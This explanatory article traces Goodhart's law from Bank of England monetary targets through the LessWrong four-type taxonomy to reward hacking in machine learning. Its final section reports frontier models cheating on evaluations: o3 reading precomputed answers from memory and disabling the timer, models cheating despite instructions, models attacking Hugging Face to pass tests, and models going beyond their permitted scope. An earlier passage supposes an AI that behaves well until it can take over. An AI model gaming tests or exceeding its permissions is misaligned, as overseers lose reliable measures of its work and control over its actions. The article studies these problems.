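# Goodhart's law and "Goodharting": from monetary policy to AI proxy optimization

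## Goodhart's 1975 remark and how it became a saying about measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then advising the Bank of England, proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Most people who quote the law today use a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They apply it well beyond economics, to exam results, hospital waiting times, police statistics and, more recently, the training of AI systems.

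Discussions of the law use the terms goal, proxy and target. Suppose a school's goal is for its pupils to read well. Reading ability is slow to test, so the school counts library loans instead, because pupils who borrow more books have tended to read better. The loan count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal because the two have gone together. If the school then offers a prize to the class with the most loans, the count becomes a target, a measure that someone tries to move or is rewarded for moving. Pupils can now help their class win by borrowing books they don't read.

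### Broad money in Britain, 1970–74

In Goodhart's case the goal was low inflation. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, and prices respond slowly to the things it can set, such as interest rates. In the early 1970s central banks therefore looked for an intermediate target that they could monitor and influence, and many chose the quantity of money. This can be measured in several ways. In Britain, the broad measure, M3, included interest-bearing savings deposits, while the narrow measure, M1, did not. Goodhart explains in *Goodhart's law*, a first-person encyclopedia entry, that each country tended to choose the measure that had until then kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes not adjusted for inflation).

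The relationship in question was an equation for the demand for money, that is, for how much money people and firms choose to hold. Graham Hacche of the Bank of England set out a typical version in 1974:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on assets they could hold instead. Actual holdings move a fixed fraction of the way towards M* each quarter. Hacche fixed a₂ at 1, so that doubling prices doubles the number of pounds people want to hold. If the other coefficients stay constant, a policymaker can use the equation to infer changes in incomes from the money stock, or to work out how far to raise interest rates to slow the growth of money.

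British officials came to this idea late. Through the 1960s they followed the Radcliffe Report of 1959, which *The 1981 Budget* quotes as calling the money supply "not by itself a reliable policy measure". In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated the demand for money from British data and found it quite stable, for both M1 and M3. The Bank preferred M3, largely because it could trace movements in M3 to bank lending and other sources of credit. British banks had worked under direct limits on lending almost continuously since 1939, and Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank cited the equation as one argument for lifting them. If the demand for money was predictable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

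The reform, Competition and Credit Control, appeared as a consultative document on 14 May 1971. Goodhart calls it a decisive break with direct controls in *Competition and credit control* (2015). By September the large clearing banks had given up their agreement on interest rates. They began to bid for big deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for money deposited at a market rate of interest. These counted towards M3 but not M1.

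The equation for M3 failed almost at once. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two quarters. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1 rose by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%.

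Hacche argued that the reform had made deposits inside M3 a much better investment. The private sector's certificates of deposit, excluding those held by banks, rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in the five quarters to the end of 1972. At times a creditworthy company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money at another and keep the difference, which added to M3 without anyone earning or spending more. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation from late 1971 onwards, the fit improved, but the other coefficients also shifted, so the new rate cannot have been the full explanation. Some economists argued instead that the authorities had let too much money into the economy. Hacche replied that a general excess of money should have shown up in M1 as well, and it had not.

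That is a good reply, but it does not clear monetary policy of blame. Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown to the new competition between banks, and concedes that policy in 1972–73 was far too weak. M3 did surge before inflation did, and most British monetarists concluded that broad money had been the right thing to watch. The equation the Bank had relied on, however, had demonstrably failed.

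Popular accounts often attach the law to an episode that fits it well but began five years after Goodhart's remark. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law* ties it to the monetary targets of the Thatcher government. In 1980 the government made £M3, the sterling version of broad money, the centrepiece of its financial strategy, although the Bank and Goodhart personally had warned that its link with incomes was too weak for that role. That summer, as the government removed the last direct control on bank deposits, £M3 jumped by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s while inflation fell.

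### A footnote in Sydney, and two neighbouring ideas

Goodhart made the remark at a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. The conference papers were published in 1976, and two were by Goodhart. According to the bank's bibliography, the first reference to the law is in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control. In 1997 he put it more bluntly, leaving out "tend to".

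Britain was only part of the evidence. Money equations had gone wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in whichever total the central bank had picked as its favourite. A governor of the Bank of Canada put the experience this way: "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us." (Goodhart credits the quip to John Crow in 1997 and to Gerald Bouey in the encyclopedia entry.)

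Goodhart has never claimed much for the observation. The 1997 memoir calls it a "jocular footnote", and the encyclopedia entry describes a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. That modesty seems right, because the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have strained any equation in those years. The timing also fits the remark poorly. West Germany published the first monetary target only in late 1974, and the United States followed in 1975, after most of the damage to such equations. Britain did have some earlier pressure from official objectives. According to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, the Bank and the Treasury were following unpublished objectives for the money supply from 1971, five years before a chancellor announced one. But the banks that expanded M3 were competing for market share under new rules, not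 trying to hit or dodge an official number.

This is why economists usually group the law with the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that people adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so a relationship estimated under one policy cannot predict what will happen under another. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can drop the custom of buying rings and still marry and have children. Steele considers Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, who thought forecasters could remove this source of error by modelling how people will respond to the new policy.

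Goodhart agrees that the law contains the core of the Lucas critique, but he adds that the authorities respond to the target too, which the critique leaves out. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to meet it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a related conclusion while studying how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one case, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. In another, where city officials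 judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, one researcher believed, some they had not committed.

There is some dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Jeff Rodamar concluded in 2018 that Campbell did. *Goodhart Campbell convergent discovery*, a web note that summarises Rodamar's findings, dates Campbell's presentations to May and October 1974, with forerunners back to about 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. The dates favour Campbell, but the two made different claims. Campbell wrote about people who distort a number, or their own work, because someone is judging them by it, while Goodhart wrote about an equation that stopped forecasting. Campbell has the better case for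 priority on the idea most people now call Goodhart's law, because he had already written that test scores lose their value as indicators when they become the goal of teaching.

### From "regularity" to "measure"

The wording changed two decades later, through scholars who studied accountability rather than money. In a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin gave Goodhart's law as the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In this version, "measure" replaced Goodhart's "statistical regularity", and "target" replaced "pressure" for control. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded the rule into the sentence most people know. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997) discussed the audit of British universities, which by then had to account to national bodies for their teaching, research and administration, and it credited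 Hoskin with describing the idea as Goodhart's law. The new version spread quickly. By 2001 McIntyre (2000), on a Cambridge University web page, was presenting Strathern's sentence as a more succinct and general statement of the law.

Strathern's example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree that British employers often ask for. She wrote that the more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less the grade helps tell them apart.

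A little information theory shows how much is lost. If a share p of students gets the grade, then learning whether a particular student got it carries, on average,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Take two made-up percentages. When 30% of students get a 2.1 or better, H is about 0.88 bits. When 90% do, it is about 0.47. An employer who reads "2.1" on an application learns 1.74 bits in the first case and only 0.15 in the second, while the rare applicant without one now stands out sharply. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. The students may all have worked harder and learned more, and the examiners may have marked every paper to the old standard.

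The formula also shows that a grade can become more informative as it becomes more common. H peaks at one bit when half the students get the grade, and falls as the share moves away from half in either direction. *A Degree of Uncertainty*, a report on British degree results, found that the proportion of students with a First, the top class, rose from 7% in 1997 to 13% in 2009. By the same arithmetic, knowing whether a student had a First gave an employer more information on average in 2009 (about 0.56 bits) than in 1997 (about 0.37), even though each First had become less impressive. Strathern's point holds for a grade that most students already get.

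Strathern's version is far removed from monetary policy at the Bank of England. Goodhart has been relaxed about that, and the encyclopedia entry describes Strathern as restating the same concept, although some later writers argue that the popular sentence misstates the law. Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities, such as broad money and nominal income, and testing it requires figures for both. The deposits that swelled M3 in 1973 existed, and the Bank counted them, but the inference from M3 to incomes failed. Strathern's sentence mentions only the measure, so the reader has to work out what it was measuring. For example, a 2.1 that 90% of students reach may still be a good measure of whether someone has learned the syllabus, but a poor one for choosing between two applicants.

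## "Goodharting" on LessWrong and the four ways a proxy fails

Strathern's sentence seems to apply only when someone sets a target and someone chases it. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, came to apply the law to any process that searches for high values of a proxy.

A user called blogospheroid introduced the law to the forum in March 2010, in *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*. In the post's account, managers want something they cannot easily define, G, so they give their staff a simpler target, G*, that has gone along with it so far. Some employees try to serve both. Those who pursue only G* have less to juggle, so they get ahead, and the link between G* and G weakens until it breaks. The best-known illustration in the post is the Soviet factory that made tiny nails when planners counted nails, and a few giant ones when planners weighed them. (The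 giant nail comes from a joke in the satirical magazine Krokodil.)

One commenter described an internet provider that judged its support staff by the number of cases they closed. Staff closed emailed cases without investigating them, and when customers wrote back, each reply opened a new case to close. The commenter persuaded the company to count the hours customers waited for a satisfactory answer, and changed the software so that a reply returned the case to its old place in the queue. The commenter later left the company and did not know whether the fix had lasted.

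In May 2010 another user, Alexandros, applied the same idea to Google and called it "optimization by proxy". Google's original ranking method treated links to a page as a sign of its quality. This worked well while people linked to pages for their own reasons, but once site owners knew that links raised a page's rank, some built networks of sites just to supply links. In a follow-up later that month, *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, Alexandros considered adding records of users' behaviour to the ranking. This would defeat most amateurs but make cheating more lucrative for the serious manipulators who remained, since they could use hacked sites and networks of infected computers.

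The support staff and the site owners all gained by moving the proxy. An essay written in 2010 and later posted to the forum gives an example in which nobody cheats. An owner asks an extremely powerful robot for a mango. The robot has learned the rule that a mango is less than a metre across and contains at least a million strands of mango DNA, which correctly separates every past mango from everything else. So it builds a small yellow sphere and fills it with mango DNA. The rule had never failed before because nobody had been able to make such an object.

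The definition on LessWrong's wiki changed in a similar way. An early version of the page, *Goodhart's law*, was about indicators that someone makes "a target of a social or economic policy". The revision history shows that editors later replaced the reference to policy with "optimization pressure", which is still the wording today. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for, or pushes towards, high values of the proxy. An employer who hires the best of a million applicants on a test applies much more of it than one who hires the best of ten. Natural selection and computer programs can apply it too, without any intention to cheat.

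Forum users also turned the name into a verb. In its main sense, to Goodhart is to optimize a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. On 1 July 2018 Ben Pace, in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, wondered "which type of goodharting power really is". An undated comment under a December 2017 post also uses the word and may be older. By December 2019 the word had appeared in a post title, Stuart Armstrong's "When Goodharting is optimal".

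Some writers use the verb more loosely. *The Natural State is Goodhart*, a March 2023 post by the user devansh, treats Goodharting as what people and institutions do unless they make an effort not to. For example, air travellers say they want more legroom and fewer delays, but when they book, the website lists flights by price. Nobody has set the travellers a target. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the verb too, with their own meanings.

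### Four types

In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant published the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms and illustrated each with an example about height and basketball. A few months later, Manheim and Garrabrant added subtypes and defined Goodhart effects in general as cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

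Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and the hardest to avoid. A person who selects for a high proxy score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, such as luck or measurement error. In Garrabrant's example, height helps at basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

Suppose that the proxy U is the goal V plus some noise X, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the expected value of the goal, given a proxy score of u, is

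E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

Someone who scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and the other half of the score is, on average, noise. The highest scorer is still the best choice, because a score of 3 implies an expected value of only 1.5. However, the person who scored 4 will be better than the person who scored 3 only about 69% of the time.

More optimization pressure widens the gap but still helps. The best of ten candidates will on average score about 2.2 and have a goal value of 1.1. For the best of a thousand, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The shortfall has doubled, and so has the result. (Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are less rare than under a normal distribution, can change this.)

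Garrabrant therefore advises still choosing the highest score but expecting less from it, and looking for a proxy that follows the goal more closely. A second test with independent errors can show how much less to expect. If everyone who scored 4 on the first test took the second, they would average 2. Machine-learning researchers do much the same when they set some data aside for testing.

With extremal Goodhart, by contrast, pushing the proxy harder can make the result worse. Extreme values of the proxy may occur only in conditions very different from those in which people observed the original relationship. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but that trend would have failed for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

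Garrabrant's mathematical version keeps the correlated normal variables but adds a limit on what is possible. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the regressional example, but no case can have U² + V² above 36. The limit hardly matters for moderate scores, but when U is close to 6, V must be close to zero.

| Proxy score | Expected goal value, no limit | Expected goal value, with the limit |
|---|---|---|
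| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 | 2.95 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0 |

A modest search would not reveal this. In a thousand random draws from the limited distribution, the highest score is below 5 about nine times in ten, and in that range a higher score almost always predicts a higher goal value. A much larger search would eventually find a score close to 6, where the proxy is at its highest and the goal value is no better than average.

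Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the model was always too simple. An analyst fits a straight line or a low-degree polynomial to ordinary cases, where the neglected terms are small, and selection then moves to a region where they are large. In the second, the relationship changes beyond some point. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so the highest readings no longer bear the usual relation to damage. The mango rule is closer to the first kind, since it never fully described a mango. A bad extrapolation is a Goodhart effect only if the search for high proxy values is what takes someone out of the familiar range.

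The remedy is to settle for a proxy score that is high but not extreme. One method is quantilization, in which the optimizer picks at random from, for example, the top 1% of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. Another is regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme or needlessly complicated solutions. In the table, either would be worth using near a score of 6, but with no limit both would only sacrifice some of the gain. It is therefore important to know whether a disappointing result is regressional or extremal, and the proxy score alone is not enough to tell.

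Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. The two may have been correlated because the goal causes the proxy, or because a third thing causes both. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts to practise. Height is the goal here and basketball skill is the proxy. The example would not work with the roles reversed, because being taller does help a person play basketball. Steele's example of restricting wedding ring sales is also causal Goodhart.

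In such situations, selecting cases that already have a high proxy value is safer than intervening to raise it. Someone who wants a group of tall people but can't measure them could sensibly pick good basketball players. By Garrabrant's test, a problem is causal if it disappears when people only select for a high proxy value and returns when they push the value up. Where selection is impossible, the remedy is to check that the proxy causes the goal before raising the proxy.

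Manheim and Garrabrant add cases in which the intervention breaks a relationship that used to hold. A developer may use a good model of wind speeds to site windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher may coach pupils in general test-taking skills, which raises their marks on two tests but weakens the relationship between the two sets of marks. A teacher who alters the marks makes them useless as a guide to learning.

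Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different aims. Once that agent knows which proxy someone is using, it has a reason to make high values of the proxy coincide with its own aims instead of the original goal. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. Garrabrant's AI example is a system that does what people want while it is too weak to take over and then stops, so that good behaviour in training fails as a proxy for permanent good behaviour.

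A rival can do this even without touching the proxy directly. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's measure is the goal plus noise, as in the regressional example. The other agent arranges matters so that its own goal does well wherever the noise is high. Across all possible cases the regulator would see nothing odd. But when the regulator selects for a high score, this also selects for high noise, and with it for what the other agent wants. They treat cases in which the regulator pays people to raise the measure separately, as "cobra effects", after a story in which colonial officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. (They are careful to call the history "supposed".)

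Garrabrant offers much less of a remedy here. Employers can keep their measures secret, though this is unlikely to work against an opponent much cleverer than they are. Garrabrant also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that nobody else can influence the outcome. If the only aim is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan containing somebody's hidden extras should lose to a faster plan without them. But the fastest plan might well accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers, which replaces an adversarial problem with an extremal one. Garrabrant says this is the best plan available but not a good one.

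### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, another LessWrong post, objects that the regressional type is not really Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average, even among the very tall, then height is still a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. Height was always an imperfect measure, and anyone could have predicted that choosing by height would miss the best player. The post proposes reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. It concedes that people may underestimate the error, even when the correlation is strong.

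The numbers from the regressional example partly support each side. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 across everyone, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, because their scores are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences between them. In that sense the relationship does weaken under selection, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires. The post mentions this effect but describes it as probably not what Garrabrant meant. But halving the score estimates the goal as well for the top 1% as for everyone else.

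The objection seems right about what Goodhart meant. The Bank of England's equation for M3 stopped forecasting accurately, whereas in the regressional case a correctly estimated equation keeps working. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". The regressional type is still worth keeping on the list, if only because it shows how much disappointment to expect when nothing else has gone wrong.

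The same post first calls the adversarial type too broad, then accepts it but proposes dividing it further, according to how someone gets another agent's incentives wrong. The outcome that the incentives reward most may be one that nobody wanted. Or that outcome may be fine, but the incentives mislead people on the way there. For example, if the tax is 10% on incomes up to $50,000 and 15% on the whole income above that, a person at the threshold who earns one more dollar owes about $2,500 more. Agents may also corrupt the information that the incentives depend on, as when executives inflate the earnings that determine their bonuses.

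David Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already called for more work on the adversarial type and described some of its subtypes. In Manheim's later view, failures that involve several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. This view also helps answer the post's remaining objection, that Garrabrant defines three types by statistics or causes and the fourth by agents, so nobody can show that the four are separate or cover everything. (The post's author had largely given up this objection, doubting that any single formalism would do.) On Manheim's account, there is no reason to expect the types to be separate, because the adversarial type describes who makes a relationship fail, while the regressional, extremal and causal types describe how it fails.

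That would explain why people find real cases hard to sort. Ben Pace, for example, tried to classify what happens when someone gains power or status and others begin to agree with them more. The case looks adversarial if the others are flattering on purpose, but Pace thought it felt more like the regressional type if they defer without meaning to deceive. Either way, their agreement becomes a worse guide to who is right.

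*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), which Mateusz wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis based on a colleague's ideas, tries to describe all four types in the same terms. It treats every case as a mistake about a causal diagram. People may be wrong about which things affect which, about the form of an effect, or about the random part. Causal Goodhart is a mistake of the first kind and extremal Goodhart is a mistake of the second, while adversarial Goodhart is one way in which the world can change between learning and acting.

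This is tidier, but it conflicts with the 2018 paper, which holds that causal Goodhart needs no misunderstanding. The two accounts differ on the windmill example. A developer who knows exactly how much each windmill slows the wind will still see the old relationship break, but will have allowed for it. Mateusz's definition doesn't count this as a failure, because the result doesn't fall short of expectations. His version is more useful to someone deciding what to do, but Manheim and Garrabrant's is closer to Goodhart's own sentence, which is about a regularity that collapses, whether or not anyone saw it coming.

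Garrabrant considered the adversarial type the main mechanism behind the original law. The British episode of 1971–74 fits the causal type better, since the authorities' reform changed the link between M3 and incomes, and the companies that increased M3 had no interest in the figure. The adversarial type fits Campbell's schools and police departments, and Goodhart's later remarks about firms that manipulate an announced target.

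## What the word covers in machine learning: specification gaming, reward hacking and overoptimization

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem whenever they train a model on a score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It is first trained on vast amounts of text, so those probabilities resemble what people write, which is often not what a user wants to read. In a later round of training, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a person or a program gives each one a score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

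Nobody can write "a good answer" as a formula, so developers use a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe three common kinds. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, chosen so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

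and r then serves as the reward. The weakness is that one number has to stand for accuracy, tone, safety and everything else people care about. Developers can also replace the human raters with an AI model, but then the reward inherits that model's blind spots. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run tests. This is more objective, but a lucky guess earns as much as a sound proof.

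### A boat, a chatbot and a lucky run

Researchers have several names for what goes wrong when a system optimizes a proxy. Specification gaming means meeting the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended result. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where a higher score comes with a worse result on the goal. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Wang and colleagues treat all three as synonyms or closely related terms.

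*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells the standard example of specification gaming, in which an agent in a boat-racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. This was also reward hacking, since the agent had learned to do it from the game's score. It was overoptimization only if the agent had once raced properly and further training made it worse by turning it towards circling. An agent that started circling before it ever learned to race would have had no good performance to lose.

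A chatbot trained on ratings is more likely to improve at first, because raters prefer clear and correct answers. But they may also prefer long, confident or flattering ones, which are easier to produce. The developers have overoptimized once further gains in the rating come mainly from length and flattery, and the answers get worse. A reward model can also have stranger flaws. Rogero describes how OpenAI built one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

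In a third case, the score is inflated but nothing gets worse. Suppose a researcher trains the same model 100 times with different random seeds, and all 100 versions are equally good. If test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points too high. Since the versions are equally good, the choice doesn't matter for quality. This is a pure example of the regressional type. Picking the best-scoring seed becomes reward hacking when someone does it to win. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists running many seeds privately and sharing only the best result among the tricks of AI agents that do research.

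In the loose sense, "Goodharting" covers all of these cases, because in each the proxy rises without a matching gain on the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter sense, which requires the true reward to rise at first and then fall as optimization continues. This stricter sense covers the overoptimized chatbot but not the lucky run, and it covers the boat only if the boat raced better earlier in training.

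### How a rare answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand, in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and its correlation with quality across the model's starting output is 0.88, so a developer who checked a sample of ordinary answers would probably be satisfied with it.

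Developers usually train a model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, λ × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means more optimization pressure.

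| λ | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, and quality improves. Once B has almost no probability left, the only way to raise the reward further is to move probability from A to C, which adds 0.02 to the reward but lowers quality by 0.5. This is Goodharting in the strict sense, and it can't be detected from the reward column alone.

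Gans argues that developers should often leave the model unchanged and choose among its answers afterwards, which makes it easier to change the criteria later. This does not help if they use the same faulty reward to choose. The highest-reward answer out of five has an average quality of 0.84. With a hundred answers, the batch contains C 87% of the time, and the average falls to 0.47.

### Measuring the rise and fall

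Plotting such a curve for a real language model requires many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, optimized a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

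They measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL and found that simple curves fitted the gold score well:

Picking the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β in the first case and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the second, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

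The experiment is limited because the gold score, which served as the "truth", also came from a reward model. It measured how one reward model's scores diverged from those of another that had learned from it. If both models shared a flaw, such as overrating confident prose, the gold score would not have shown the damage.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is safe however hard someone optimizes it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Almost no proxy is unhackable if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random. The proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same expected reward. This is because both expected rewards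 are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and two linear functions that increase in different directions always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

This result shows that a bad change exists, but training may never make it. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often it does. They generated many small simulated worlds, drew a true reward at random for each, and made ten proxies by blending it in varying proportions with a second random reward. They then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure is a poor guide to how often a developer's proxy will fail, because nobody designed these proxies to match the true reward well.

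A made-up, two-dimensional example shows the geometry. A robot can spend up to an hour in total on mopping and dusting. An hour of mopping adds 3 points to the true score and an hour of dusting adds 2, but the proxy reverses these values. The robot starts idle and follows whatever route raises the proxy fastest, adding three minutes of dusting for every two of mopping. Both scores rise until the hour is full, when the true score is 2.4 and the proxy score is 2.6. After that, the proxy score can rise only if the robot replaces mopping with dusting. Once it only dusts, the proxy score has risen to 3 and the true score has fallen to 2.

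On a graph of mopping against dusting, the directions in which the two scores rise fastest are only 23 degrees apart. Problems begin when the robot reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to change direction. In larger problems, training reaches many such boundaries, and each turn moves it further from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. The developer assumes a maximum angle between the true and proxy directions. Training stops when the angle between its next step and the proxy direction, plus this maximum, would exceed 90 degrees, because the true reward might then fall. In the example, swapping mopping for dusting is 79 degrees from the proxy direction, so with a maximum of 23 degrees, training stops when the robot's hour is full. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents Goodharting if the assumed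 maximum is right. But the rule also stops training in some cases where continuing would have helped, for instance if dusting were worth even more than the proxy implied. It also requires a good estimate of how wrong the proxy is, which developers seldom have.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Much of the evidence from the strongest models comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on long tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to write fast code for a graphics chip. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that answer as its own. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly.

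METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and occurred in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. The true rates could be higher on both benchmarks, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

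Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a race, o3 could tell that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether the plan for the graphics-chip code followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when told not to cheat, and 19 of 20 when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. These differences mean little with so few runs, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem. METR knew of only one case in which human testers, who were paid more for better scores, had cheated in a comparable way.

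METR also points out that "reward hacking" is a slightly loose name for cheating on a test, because a model receives no reward during the test. The cheating is evidence of what earned reward in training.

The problem continued in 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Study results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

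OpenAI's models have improved on at least one measure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, the test covers only one kind of cheating, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

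METR had to infer what earned reward in training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, chose the reward themselves. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions its accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than a coin toss, to 7.2%. (The training curves and some other results come from a smaller set of 84.)

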